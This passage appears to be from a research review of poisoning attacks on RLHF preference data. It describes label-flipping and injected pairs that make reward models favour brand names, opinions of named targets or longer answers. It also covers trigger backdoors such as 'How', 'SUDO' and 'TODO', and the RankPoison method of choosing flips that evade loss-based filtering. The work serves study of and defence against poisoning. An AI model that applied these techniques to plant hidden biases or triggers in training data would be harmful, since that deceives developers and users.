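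Because each flip has a fixed effect, the attacker can plan the whole attack before training starts. The attacker must find a set of flips whose shifts add up to exactly what would make the target policy the best fit. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper proves that the attack needs at least as many flips as the size of the required shift divided by 2β. It also gives conditions under which no attack within a certain budget can succeed. These conditions tend to hold when the required shift is large and the available flips push in many different directions.

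The experiments used pairs from SHP. In one, the researchers chose seven of 50 pairs to flip, calculated the shift this would cause, and tested whether their algorithms could recover the flips from the shift alone. Both algorithms found all seven, and the faster one took about a ten-thousandth of a second. The test was favourable because the researchers built the target from flips, so they knew a solution existed. A target such as "name Lumo more often" may have no solution, for instance when the data never mention Lumo.

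Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, point out that many different sets of flips can produce the same reward model, because only the sum of their effects on the features matters. An attacker who has found one set can look for a smaller one with the same sum. If labels can change by fractions, this search is a linear programming problem. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features compared with the number of pairs, since more sets of flips then give the same sum. Real labels can't change by fractions unless several annotators judge each pair, so an attacker may not be able to achieve the theoretical minimum.

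### Objections to the simple model

Reward models are neural networks, so describing them as adding a single bonus for an attribute may be inaccurate. Kusaka and colleagues note that their last step is linear, with the score being a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. But training usually changes the embedding too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that the effect of a flip then depends on the model's current parameters, so an attacker can't plan with as much certainty.

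Neural reward models can be easier to poison than linear ones. On the Amazon data, Wu and colleagues needed to flip 10% of the labels for full success against a linear model but only 5% against a neural one. A flexible model can probably raise the score of one answer without disturbing many others. The same flexibility could hinder an attacker who wants to promote an attribute in all answers. If all the injected prompts were about laundry, a neural reward model might learn to reward Lumo only in answers about laundry.

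A second problem is that an answer with one attribute usually has others. An answer that names Lumo also names a product, so the reward model might learn to favour products in general. Clean data can prevent this. Suppose that in 2,000 clean pairs, only one of the two answers names some other product, and that answer wins half the time. Those pairs fix the bonus for naming a product at 0, so the best fit gives the whole 3.9 to Lumo. If every injected answer also used the phrase "fresh every time", and no clean answer did, the injected pairs would fit equally well whether the bonus went to the name or the slogan. Part of the bonus might then go to the slogan, and answers that named Lumo without it would gain less. An attacker could avoid this by varying the wording.

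Length is harder to isolate because longer answers often contain more detail, and thousands of clean pairs differ in both. An attack on length may therefore train the reward model to favor detail as well, which would make the attack less precise but also harder to notice.

The most serious objection is that regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, could suppress a preference that rests on few pairs. A common form adds a penalty of (λ/2) × w² to the total loss, which pulls w towards zero. The table shows the best fit for Lumo's bonus at several penalty strengths.

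| Penalty strength λ | 1,000 injected pairs | 19 flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The two attacks look almost equally strong without a penalty, but the flips lose most of their effect as the penalty grows, because only 40 pairs support the preference. The injected pairs keep much more of their effect, and even at λ = 100 they would leave the Lumo answer with an 83% chance of winning. The penalty barely changes w for length, because so many pairs help determine it.

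Regularization also determines how many pairs an attack needs when the attribute is absent from the clean data. Without it, even one injected pair would leave w with no finite best value, because increasing w would always lower the loss. Nika and colleagues' formula for this case gives λ × w² / 0.278 pairs, or about 56 pairs for w = 3.9 and λ = 1. Doubling the penalty doubles the number. A developer could make the penalty very strong, but that would also suppress useful preferences that appear in only a few pairs, such as one for answers that warn against mixing bleach with ammonia.

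Ordinary training includes some regularization. Baumgärtner and colleagues went through the data only once and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. On HH-RLHF, each batch of 32 pairs contained one or two injected pairs on average. The reward models still preferred the poisoned answers to the original winners in 80% of comparisons when the target sentiment was negative and 95% when it was positive.

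## Rewarding a name and an opinion of it

A reward model that favours every mention of Lumo also favours the sentence "Lumo ruins cotton". Few advertisers would want that, so it helps to separate three aims that an attack on a name can have:

- Rewarding any mention means that an answer scores higher if it names Lumo, whatever it says about the product. This might suit a new brand that mostly needs people to have heard of it.
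- Rewarding a favourable mention means that praise for Lumo raises the score but criticism doesn't.
- Rewarding a hostile mention means that criticism raises the score but praise doesn't. A competitor might want this, or a political campaign that dislikes a particular charity.

A rival might also want chatbots not to name Lumo. The demotion attack tested by Wu and colleagues comes closest to this, although it lowers the scores of selected answers rather than every answer containing a certain name. On their language model, demotion needed no more flipped labels than promotion did.

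Describing these aims takes two bonuses, p for an answer that praises Lumo and c for one that criticises it, each measured against a similar answer that leaves the name out. If p and c are both 3, the attacker has rewarded any mention of Lumo. If p is 3 and c is −1, the attacker has rewarded praise and penalised criticism. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure attribute preference twice, once with praise and once with criticism.

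### Three kinds of injected pair

Most of the evidence comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues, who tried to plant opinions of six targets: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They chose a mix of common and rarer names, and wanted to cover both commercial and political motives. For each target, they ran one attack that rewarded praise and one that rewarded criticism, on both SHP and the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. This produced 24 poisoned reward models, all built from FLAN-T5 XL, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters.

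Another Google model, PaLM 2, wrote the planted answers by rewriting the original winners. Some of the rewrites were odd and worse than the originals, so a reward model that prefers them is choosing the worse answer. To a question about facial wrinkles, the favourable version repeated the original advice and added that Coca Cola had been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years. The hostile version claimed that the drink makes people look older. Asked for a major battle of the American Civil War, PaLM 2 wrote about Pfizer's vaccine instead.

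The researchers combined the planted answers with the original losing answers in three ways. The table shows all three ways for an attacker who wants praise for Lumo. An attacker who wants criticism would swap "praises" and "criticises" throughout.

| Labelled better | Labelled worse | What the pair teaches | Pairs in HH-RLHF | Pairs in SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that praises Lumo | Original losing answer | Praise for Lumo is good | 1,000 | 2,000 |
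| Answer that praises Lumo | Answer that criticises Lumo | Praise is better than criticism | 500 | 750 |
| Original losing answer | Answer that criticises Lumo | Criticism is worse than silence | 500 | 750 |

The 1,000 pairs that set praise against an original losing answer raise p but don't determine c. The pairs that set praise against criticism widen the gap between p and c, and the pairs in which criticism loses to an answer without the name push c below zero. The last two sets are the contrast pairs, because they train the reward model to score answers lower when they mention the target with the wrong sentiment.

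Contrast pairs have a drawback, because some of them put the name on the losing side. Suppose a reward model could detect the name Lumo but not the opinion. In the HH-RLHF attack, the answer naming Lumo would win in 1,000 pairs and lose in 500. In another 500 pairs, both answers name Lumo, so any bonus for the name would cancel out. The best-fitting bonus would be ln(2), or about 0.7, which gives an answer that names Lumo a 67% chance of winning against one that doesn't. The attacker can improve on that chance only if the reward model also learns to detect the opinion.

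The pairs that rank an originally rejected answer above a good answer rewritten to include criticism are also the most likely to look wrong to someone reading the data. On SHP, clean reward models agreed with such labels only about 20% of the time.

### How strongly the reward models took to the name

The injected pairs barely changed clean accuracy, which stayed at 71.8% on HH-RLHF and rose from 72.6% to 72.7% on SHP. This would be expected if very few of the clean test pairs mention the target.

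The most informative test compared a planted answer with the original *winning* answer to the same prompt. No such pair appeared in training, where both kinds of answer were always winners. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the planted answer, averaged over the six targets.

| Dataset | Target sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Praise | 31% | 95% |
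| HH-RLHF | Criticism | 14% | 80% |
| SHP | Praise | 62% | 91% |
| SHP | Criticism | 67% | 89% |

The attack had much more effect on HH-RLHF than on SHP, although the poisoned reward models look about equally biased on the two datasets. It raised the average preference for the planted answers from 22% to 88% on HH-RLHF and from 65% to 90% on SHP. The clean SHP models already preferred most of the planted answers, perhaps because PaLM 2's text is tidier than the average Reddit user's.

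The poisoned models also learned to reward the target sentiment. When both answers named the target, these models scored the one with that sentiment higher 92% of the time on each dataset, compared with about 50% for clean models.

The poisoned models rejected the wrong sentiment less consistently when the other answer didn't mention the target. On HH-RLHF, they preferred the original winner to a wrong-sentiment mention in 79% of comparisons, compared with 78% for clean models. The contrast pairs had kept c from rising but hadn't lowered it much. On SHP, the figure was 35% for clean models and 71% for poisoned ones, so there the contrast pairs did make the models less likely to prefer wrong-sentiment mentions.

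That SHP average hides some failures. In the attack that rewarded praise for Coca Cola, the reward model ranked *criticism* of Coca Cola above the original winner 77% of the time. The figure was 65% for Pfizer and 17% for Antifa. Praise of Coca Cola still beat criticism 87% of the time. That may be good enough for the attacker, since best-of-N keeps only the top answer and the reward model will usually rank praise above criticism if the policy produces both. But if the policy produces criticism of Coca Cola and no praise, the reward model may well pick the criticism.

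### An opinion costs more data than a name

Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained some reward models without contrast pairs and others with fewer injected pairs in total. Together these experiments show how much poisoned data it takes to make a reward model favor an opinion of a name. All figures in the table are averages over the six targets and both sentiments.

| Dataset | Injected pairs | Contrast pairs among them | Planted answer beats original winner | Target sentiment beats wrong sentiment | Original winner beats wrong-sentiment mention |
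|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0 | 0 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| HH-RLHF | 1,000 | 0 | 99.6% | 62% | 0.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 1,000 | 500 | 86% | 58% | 21% |
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 | 1,000 | 88% | 92% | 79% |
| SHP | 0 | 0 | 65% | 49% | 35% |
| SHP | 2,000 | 0 | 98% | 56% | 2% |
| SHP | 2,000 | 1,000 | 79% | 84% | 61% |
| SHP | 3,500 | 1,500 | 90% | 92% | 71% |

Without contrast pairs, the reward models preferred almost any answer that named the target. They chose planted answers over original winners at least 98% of the time, and they chose answers that mentioned the target with the wrong sentiment nearly as often, even though every target mention in their injected pairs had the right sentiment. The two bonuses, p and c, rose together.

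This is probably because the name was easier to learn than the praise. The name appears in nearly the same form in every planted answer, while the praise might be a joke in one answer, a slogan in the next and a claim about vaccines in a third. Rewarding the name alone fits all the injected pairs, and nothing in the data penalises the model for also rewarding criticism that contains the name.

Some of the models even favoured the opposite sentiment to the one the attacker wanted. After an attack on HH-RLHF that showed them only hostile mentions, they scored hostile mentions above favourable ones just 46% of the time, though this was up from 35% for clean models.

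The fairest comparison is between attacks of the same size. With 1,000 pairs on HH-RLHF, an attacker can get near-total preference for a name. Using half of those pairs for contrast lowers that preference to 86% and gives hardly any control over the opinion. The 58% average for opinion combines 80% for praise with 35% for criticism, so the contrast pairs gave no measurable control when the attacker wanted criticism. The attacker needs about 2,000 pairs to get the opinion right nine times out of ten. On SHP, 2,000 pairs with contrast did fairly well on opinion, but the preference for the planted answer over the original winner fell from 98% to 79%.

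So an attacker who only wants a name mentioned needs fewer pairs than one who also cares what the chatbot says about it, and gets a stronger preference from them. The experiments don't show how few pairs would work for a name alone, because Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't try fewer than 1,000 without contrast.

### Why criticism was harder to plant on HH-RLHF

On HH-RLHF, the planted answer beat the original winner 95% of the time when the attacker wanted praise and 80% when the attacker wanted criticism. The attack raised these rates by about the same amount, 65 percentage points for praise and 67 for criticism, so the rate for criticism ended lower mainly because it started lower.

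The sources of the data may explain the low starting point. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF probably disliked answers that insulted a soft drink partway through, whereas SHP comes from Reddit, where sarcasm and complaints can earn many votes. Clean SHP models rated hostile rewrites slightly higher than favourable ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets, so this is only a plausible account.

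On HH-RLHF, the reward models preferred hostile planted answers to original losing answers only 86% of the time, compared with 97% for favourable ones, even though the attack had trained the models directly on this comparison. In theory, the best fit gives hostile answers a larger bonus to make up for their weaker content and low starting scores, but the models didn't quite reach that fit.

One possible explanation is that training, a single pass through the data with dropout, ended before the bonus was large enough. Another is that hostility is a common attribute and Lumo isn't. If a sour reply loses to a pleasant one in many clean pairs, those pairs keep the reward for hostility low, much as clean pairs keep the preference for length from changing. The reward model would then have to learn that hostility is bad except towards one target, which is a more complicated rule than "praise for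 this target is good".

Results for a smaller reward model fit the idea that the hostile rule is harder to learn. The researchers repeated the HH-RLHF attack on FLAN-T5 Large, which has 770 million parameters. This model preferred favourable planted answers to the original winners 93% of the time, almost as often as the larger model did, but preferred hostile ones only 54% of the time. On SHP, the figures were 93% for favourable answers and 88% for hostile ones, so the smaller model gave little protection there.

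The preference also varied by target. With hostile planted answers on HH-RLHF, it ranged from 71% for Coca Cola and 73% for refugees to 92% for Planned Parenthood, with no obvious pattern. Each figure comes from one attack, so some of the variation may be chance.

### Swapping the name

A reward model might learn to give high scores to the kind of passage in which Coca Cola tends to appear, with the name itself having little effect. To check this, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target in the planted answers with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, and again compared the planted answers with the original winners. If the name drives the model's preference for the planted answers, that preference should fall after the swap.

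The figure fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. The researchers conclude that the reward models were sensitive to the name and that the attack didn't rely strongly on accidental patterns in PaLM 2's writing.

On HH-RLHF, clean reward models preferred the planted answers only 22% of the time. If they would have preferred the swapped versions about as often, which the paper doesn't test, the attack raised the preference for the target by 66 points and for its substitute by 42. On that assumption, nearly two-thirds of the effect also applied to a name that didn't have to appear in the injected pairs. The same calculation for SHP gives about 43%.

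How far the preference fell depended a lot on the substitute. The table averages the results over both datasets and both sentiments.

| Target | Substitute | Average fall in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Antifa | FARC | 36 |
| Planned Parenthood | Family planning clinics | 23 |
| Shell | BP | 23 |
| Pfizer | Merck | 16 |
| Refugees | Migrants | 9 |
| Coca Cola | Pepsi | 9 |

Similarity probably explains some of this. "Migrants" is close in meaning to "refugees", while FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, has little in common with Antifa beyond left-wing politics. A reward model that starts as a language model already represents similar things in similar ways, so a bonus for one is likely to apply to the others too. Shell and BP are an exception, despite being very similar companies.

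The preference barely fell (87.1% to 86.9%) in one case, the attack on SHP that rewarded criticism of Coca Cola. The planted answers may explain this. In a published example, the hostile answer compares Coca Cola to bed bugs and recommends Pepsi as a remedy for both. If many of the planted answers recommended Pepsi, the attack was promoting Pepsi as well as criticizing Coca Cola.

Similarity between names can't be the only source of the remaining preference. The swapped answers were still PaLM 2's rewrites, with a brand or a cause worked into them and often a promotional tone. A reward model could have learned to score any of these features highly. The experiment would have been more informative if it had also included rewrites that named nothing and rewrites with an unrelated name, such as a piano brand, in place of Coca Cola. If answers naming the piano brand scored as well as those naming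 Pepsi, the spillover would have little to do with soft drinks.

Spillover is a nuisance for an attacker who wants to beat a competitor, because an advertiser who pays to promote one drink would partly promote another. It matters less in politics, where someone who wants chatbots to disparage refugees probably won't mind if the chatbots disparage migrants too. Clean pairs that mention Pepsi should limit spillover somewhat by helping the reward model learn a separate bonus for Pepsi, but a general-purpose dataset may have very few of them.

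### Could the reward models have learned length instead?

Adding a name and an opinion to an answer usually makes it longer. HH-RLHF replies tend to be short, so the planted ones were often noticeably longer than the originals. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore checked how well a rule of always preferring the longer answer would do.

On HH-RLHF, this rule picks the planted answer over the original winner 77% of the time, not far below the 88% for the poisoned reward models. For hostile targets the gap is smaller, with 75% for the rule and 80% for the reward models. On their own, these figures could mean that the attack mostly taught the reward models to prefer longer answers.

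Other results make that unlikely. On clean HH-RLHF pairs, the length rule agrees with only 59% of the labels, while the poisoned reward models still agree with 72%. The rule also fails to tell praise from criticism, picking the target sentiment 47% of the time, compared with 92% for the reward models. Replacing a name with a similar one barely changes an answer's length, yet it lowered the preference by 24 points.

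Length may explain part of the preference that survived the name swap. On HH-RLHF, the planted answer was longer than the original loser in 73% of comparisons, so the longer answer won more often in the injected pairs than in the clean ones. On SHP, the longer answer won in 62% of both injected and clean pairs, and a smaller part of the effect survived the swap.

The researchers also examined whether attacks worked better when the planted answers differed more from the originals in how often each token appeared. They found a slight tendency in that direction among the reward models, but it wasn't statistically significant.

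### Whether the result holds for newer reward models

FLAN-T5 was already an old design by 2026, and Baumgärtner and colleagues could only conjecture that other models would behave similarly. No 2025 or 2026 study seems to have repeated their measurements on a modern reward model. *The Alignment Illusion* reviews eight earlier papers on poisoning RLHF in language models, and only the one by Baumgärtner and colleagues is about sentiment towards named targets.

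In the nearest follow-up, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make 22 newer language models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They used HH-RLHF and had GPT-4o-mini work the name into winning answers, much as PaLM 2 had done. The effect varied widely by model and target. On average, the attack raised the mention rate by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one in Yi-1.5-9b. In Llama-3-8b, it raised the rate by 86 points for Trump but only 6 for Tesla. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

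These results suggest that other models may not learn a planted name as readily as FLAN-T5 did, but the study differs from the earlier one in several ways. Fu and colleagues trained with DPO, so they had no separate reward model to test and instead counted names in the models' answers. They rewarded mentions of the name regardless of the opinion expressed. They also tied the name to a trigger, the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the name about as often as clean ones did.

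When the researchers changed the trigger from the question to the word "SUDO", the rise in Tesla mentions by Llama-3-8b went from 6 points to 97. The model could evidently learn to mention Tesla, but a question that could end almost any conversation may have been a poor signal for when to do so. It is hard to predict from either figure how an attack without a trigger would go.

Researchers have attacked more recent reward models, but with other aims. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, used reward models based on Llama-3 and Qwen3 in their backdoor attack. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack that weakens a reward model's judgement of safety. The attack finds safety-related features inside the reward model and uses them to choose which labels to flip. This does less damage to the scoring of ordinary chat than a simpler method based on reward scores. In principle, the same approach could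 use features related to a brand, provided the data already mentioned the brand.

For image generators, *The Alignment Illusion* shows that a reward attack can work even if annotators label every pair honestly. The attacker submits pairs in which one image is visibly worse than the other. The better image looks normal, but the reward model's image encoder represents it as similar to the target concept. Annotators pick the better image, and the reward model learns to favour the target concept for prompts with a chosen trigger. A brand name would be harder to hide from annotators who read the text.

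Two other studies describe attacks that promote names without touching preference data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the attacker plants advertising for an invented company, Gibble, in one model's instruction-tuning data, and a second model picks up the bias by learning from the first model's answers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack on pretraining data that favours one of two competing names. The researchers then compare the probabilities the model assigns to two completions that are identical except that the names are swapped.

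The same swap would work on reward models, with a clean one as the baseline. Generative reward models would need a separate test. Training on planted pairs might lead them to rate a vaccine advertisement in a bread recipe as helpful, or the problem might show up in their written judgements.

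## Rewarding longer answers

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, so longer answers cost more. Output also tends to cost more than input. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token. At that ratio, a developer who sends 100-token prompts would pay about 28% more if the answers grew from 63 tokens to 86.

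A company that charges by the token earns more from longer answers, unless they drive customers away. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra length itself, and *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) found that energy use grows linearly with output length. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which lengthens answers by adding text to the prompt, lists business competitors among the likely attackers, because long outputs tie up a rival's servers and slow service for its other users. It also mentions untrustworthy resellers of model access.

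A dishonest seller has easier options than poisoning, though. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a short prefix that, placed before the user's question, steers a model towards extra analysis and comparisons. In *Token Inflation* (2026), the provider adds copies of the model's reasoning to the bill, and one version raised the token count by 1,469% on average. Poisoning makes more sense for an outsider who can reach the training data but doesn't run the service.

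### A preference the data already contain

The two responses in almost every clean pair differ in length, but they usually don't differ in whether they mention a particular brand name. An attacker who can only flip labels therefore has many pairs to choose from when promoting longer answers, but all the correctly labeled pairs counteract the change.

Unpoisoned preference data can favour either long or short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. Safety labels can favour short answers, because refusing to help with a crime takes only a sentence or two, much less than giving useful instructions. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that longer answers tended to get higher harm scores, even among refusals. An attacker who wants long answers from a model trained on safety labels may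 first have to overcome a preference for short ones.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried exactly this. Their attack, RankPoison, was the first to use preference labels to make a language model's answers longer. It picks the labels to flip in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the losing answer is longer than the winning one.
2. Among these, keep the pairs that a clean reward model scores most nearly equal, until they make up 25% of the dataset.
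3. Among those, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, until the flips make up 5% of the dataset.

The second step protects the model's safety training. If a clean reward model puts the winner ahead by a gap d, flipping the label raises the loss on that pair by

−log sigmoid(−d) + log sigmoid(d) = d

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 4 points above the other, flipping the label raises the loss from 0.02 to 4.02, because the new label contradicts something the model had learned firmly. With a gap of 0.2, the loss only rises from 0.60 to 0.80. A flip also changes how the reward model weighs the features that differ between the two answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* extends this result from DPO to reward models. If two answers are about equally safe and one is 100 tokens longer, most of the change should be in how the model weighs length.

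PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset Wang and colleagues attacked, probably has many pairs like this, because its labels mark the safer of two answers, which may still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined a version in which 82.2% of the winning answers were unsafe and only 2.1% of the losing answers were safe, so both answers were unsafe in at least 80% of the pairs. Preferring the longer of two unsafe answers should do less damage than preferring an unsafe answer to a refusal.

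### From flipped labels to longer answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with answers. They then trained a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness labels and used PPO to train the policy. PKU-SafeRLHF has about 330,000 pairs, so poisoning 5% of them means flipping roughly 16,500 labels.

For comparison, a second attack flipped the same number of labels at random but, like RankPoison, drew only from pairs whose losing answer was longer. Any difference in their results therefore comes from RankPoison's second and third steps.

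The table gives the main results, along with those for two variations on RankPoison. One leaves out the safety filter in the second step. In the other, the developer tries to defend against the attack by removing the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss and training again.

| Preference data | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Mean answer length (tokens) | Answer longer than the clean policy's | Harmful answers |
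|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63.1 | n/a | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 46.1% | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 50.2% | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison, no safety filter | 51.7% | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |
| RankPoison, high-loss pairs removed | 49.5% | 76.8 | 65.3% | 12.0% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer on average, compared with 16% for random flips, and did less damage to safety. The extra text seems to have added little. When asked how to hotwire a car, the clean policy refused in 88 tokens, while the poisoned policy took 136 and kept repeating that hotwiring was illegal.

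A developer could easily have missed the drop in the reward model's agreement with the safety labels, from 69.9% to 69.0%. The share of harmful answers, as judged by a separate moderation model called BeaverDam-7B, rose by a third, which is more visible, but only if the developer has a clean policy to compare with. Other measures looked fine or improved. The average score from a clean reward model rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.69. When GPT-4 compared the two policies for helpfulness, it preferred the poisoned one on 18% of questions, the clean one on 12%, and neither on the rest.

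Dropping the safety filter made answers much longer, 84% longer than the clean policy's, but also more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. This is probably because many of the pairs with the largest length gaps are ones in which a short refusal was preferred to a long, detailed harmful answer. Flipping those preferences teaches the reward model to reward both length and harm.

An attacker may not have a clean reward model to filter with, so Wang and colleagues also tried filtering with BeaverDam-7B. This produced answers averaging 90.8 tokens, 8.3% of which were harmful. I would not read much into the 8.3%, since BeaverDam-7B both chose the flips and judged the results. The reward model's agreement with the safety labels fell to 65.4% with this filter, which suggests that it preserved safety less well.

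Removing high-loss pairs was a weak defence. It cut the increase in length from 22.5 tokens to 13.7, but the rate of harmful answers went up. RankPoison avoids the pairs that would stand out most, because it flips labels only where the clean reward model gave the two answers similar scores. Filtering by loss also removes some unpoisoned pairs that are hard to predict, and these may be the ones that train the reward model on difficult safety cases.

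### How well the attack holds up elsewhere

With 1% of the labels flipped, neither RankPoison nor random flipping made most of the answers longer. RankPoison needed at least 3%, or about 9,900 labels, and it worked less well above 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the safety filter, which keeps only 25% of the dataset, so an attacker who wants to flip 20% has to use most of what is left, including pairs with small differences in length.

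The attack also worked on LLaMA-13B, where the mean length rose from 68.3 to 84.5 tokens and the share of harmful answers rose only from 4.7% to 5.4%. When the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF replaced PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean rose from 42.3 to 55.1 tokens, while random flips had no effect. The attack was much weaker on OPT-6.7B, another early Meta model, where the mean rose from 54.6 to 60.9 tokens and only half of the answers were longer than the clean policy's. OPT-6.7B was a poor test, though, because 41% of its answers were harmful even after clean training.

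These experiments assume a powerful attacker. RankPoison ranks every pair in the dataset before it flips any, which an ordinary annotator could not do. The malicious training platform that Entezami and Naseh describe could do so, since all the data pass through it. Annotators could use a cruder version of the same rule and pick the longer answer whenever two seem about equally safe. But even Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers each supplied only about 4% of the comparisons, and only some of those would have been suitable, so poisoning 3% of the comparisons would probably take several annotators working together.

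Another limit is model size. Wang and colleagues say they did not have the resources to train models larger than 13 billion parameters, and they leave those to future work.

### Exclamation marks and the word "How"

Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, to see whether the method worked for other attributes. The frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%, a much larger change than the one for length.

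Exclamation marks, like Lumo, are rare in clean answers, which probably explains much of this. They are also easy for the policy to add, since it needs only one extra token and can leave the rest of the answer unchanged. A longer refusal needs more sentences, and each one could lower the score for some other reason.

The researchers also tried a backdoor version, meant to make answers longer only when the question starts with "How". They flipped labels only on pairs with that word in the prompt.

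| Questions | Preference data | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Mean answer length (tokens) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "How" | Clean | 32.9% | 65.3 | 1.9% |
| With "How" | Random flips | 58.6% | 67.1 | 9.7% |
| With "How" | RankPoison | 64.8% | 80.8 | 2.6% |
| Without "How" | Clean | 43.6% | 62.3 | 8.5% |
| Without "How" | Random flips | 44.0% | 61.3 | 19.6% |
| Without "How" | RankPoison | 44.3% | 71.1 | 14.3% |

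The reward model learned the trigger well, as its preference for longer answers almost doubled on "How" questions and hardly changed on the others. The policy was less precise. Under RankPoison, its answers became 24% longer with the trigger and 14% longer without it, and harmful answers increased mostly on questions without the trigger. Perhaps a policy that learns to write longer refusals to one kind of question also tends to write them for others.

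### An indifferent reward model and a wordier policy

After the attack, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in 50.2% of test pairs, so by that measure it did not favor longer answers. Yet the policy trained on it wrote answers that were 36% longer.

The baseline may be part of the explanation. The clean reward model chose the longer answer only 41.5% of the time, so clean training may well have shortened the policy's answers. Removing that pressure would make the poisoned policy wordier than the clean one even if nothing rewarded length. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the answers were before PPO, so it is hard to say whether the poisoned policy's answers got longer or just didn't get shorter.

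The test pairs may also be a bad guide to the policy's own answers. Suppose that the longer answer in a typical test pair loses 1 point for being less safe, and that the attack has added a bonus of 1 point for being longer. The two cancel out, so the reward model appears not to reward length. Now suppose the policy writes two refusals to the same question, one short and one padded. Both are safe, so only the bonus affects the difference in score. The longer refusal scores 1 point higher, which would give it a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula.

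This fits the data quite well. About 90% of the poisoned policy's answers were harmless, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF consists largely of unsafe ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's answers differ from those in the benchmark. Padding a refusal also seems unlikely to make it actually safer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared long refusals with short standard ones and found the same average harm score for both after rounding.

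The 50.2% figure also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues point out the same weakness in accuracy scores. If the longer answer wins by 2 points half the time and loses by 0.5 points the other half, it is ahead by 0.75 points on average. PPO uses the scores themselves, so it could still push the policy towards longer answers.

Finally, PPO might lengthen answers even if the reward model doesn't favour longer ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that with common settings, PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. PPO averages the loss over the tokens in an answer, so each token in a longer answer carries less of the penalty. They trained a small model on four mathematics problems that it always got wrong, so its reward was always −0.5, and the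 loss fell as its answers got longer.

Preference training doesn't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, so a poisoned reward model could by chance score everything lower than a clean one and cause this effect. I doubt that this explains much here, because RankPoison produced longer answers than random flips on all three base models and both datasets. It would be quite a coincidence for the scores to shift in the right direction every time.

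The share of test pairs in which the reward model prefers the longer answer is a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers will be. With random flips and the "How" trigger, the reward model preferred longer answers 58.6% of the time, but the policy's answers grew by less than two tokens. When Wang and colleagues varied how many times the reward model went through its training data, a single pass produced the reward model with the strongest preference for length but the policy with the shortest answers.

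I suspect that the mismatch between the test pairs and the policy's answers matters most, and that the clean preference for brevity adds to it. A researcher could easily check this by taking refusals from the policy, padding half of them, and measuring attribute preference and the average gap in score under the clean and poisoned reward models.

### Later attacks use example answers

No 2025 or 2026 study seems to have poisoned preference data to make answers longer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many studies that lengthen outputs by other means. The training-time attacks it describes for language models are backdoors, and the ones below all plant the behaviour through fine-tuning examples.

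*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early attack that makes models' answers longer. The researchers first asked seven models for extremely long outputs. The average length stayed below 2,000 tokens, even though the limit for the open models was set at 16,384. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuning data lacked longer answers. Adding longer poisoned examples raised the length the models could reach.

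More recent attacks aim at the reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

- In *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls how long the model reasons by repeating the word "TODO" in the prompt. Each repetition in the training examples comes with one more round of double-checking. On a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model, grew from 272 tokens to 759 with one "TODO", and reached 891 with two.
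- In *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a stilted request such as "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." The researchers poisoned between 10% and 40% of the fine-tuning data, and reasoning on mathematics problems became up to 17 times longer or more, with little effect on the final answers.

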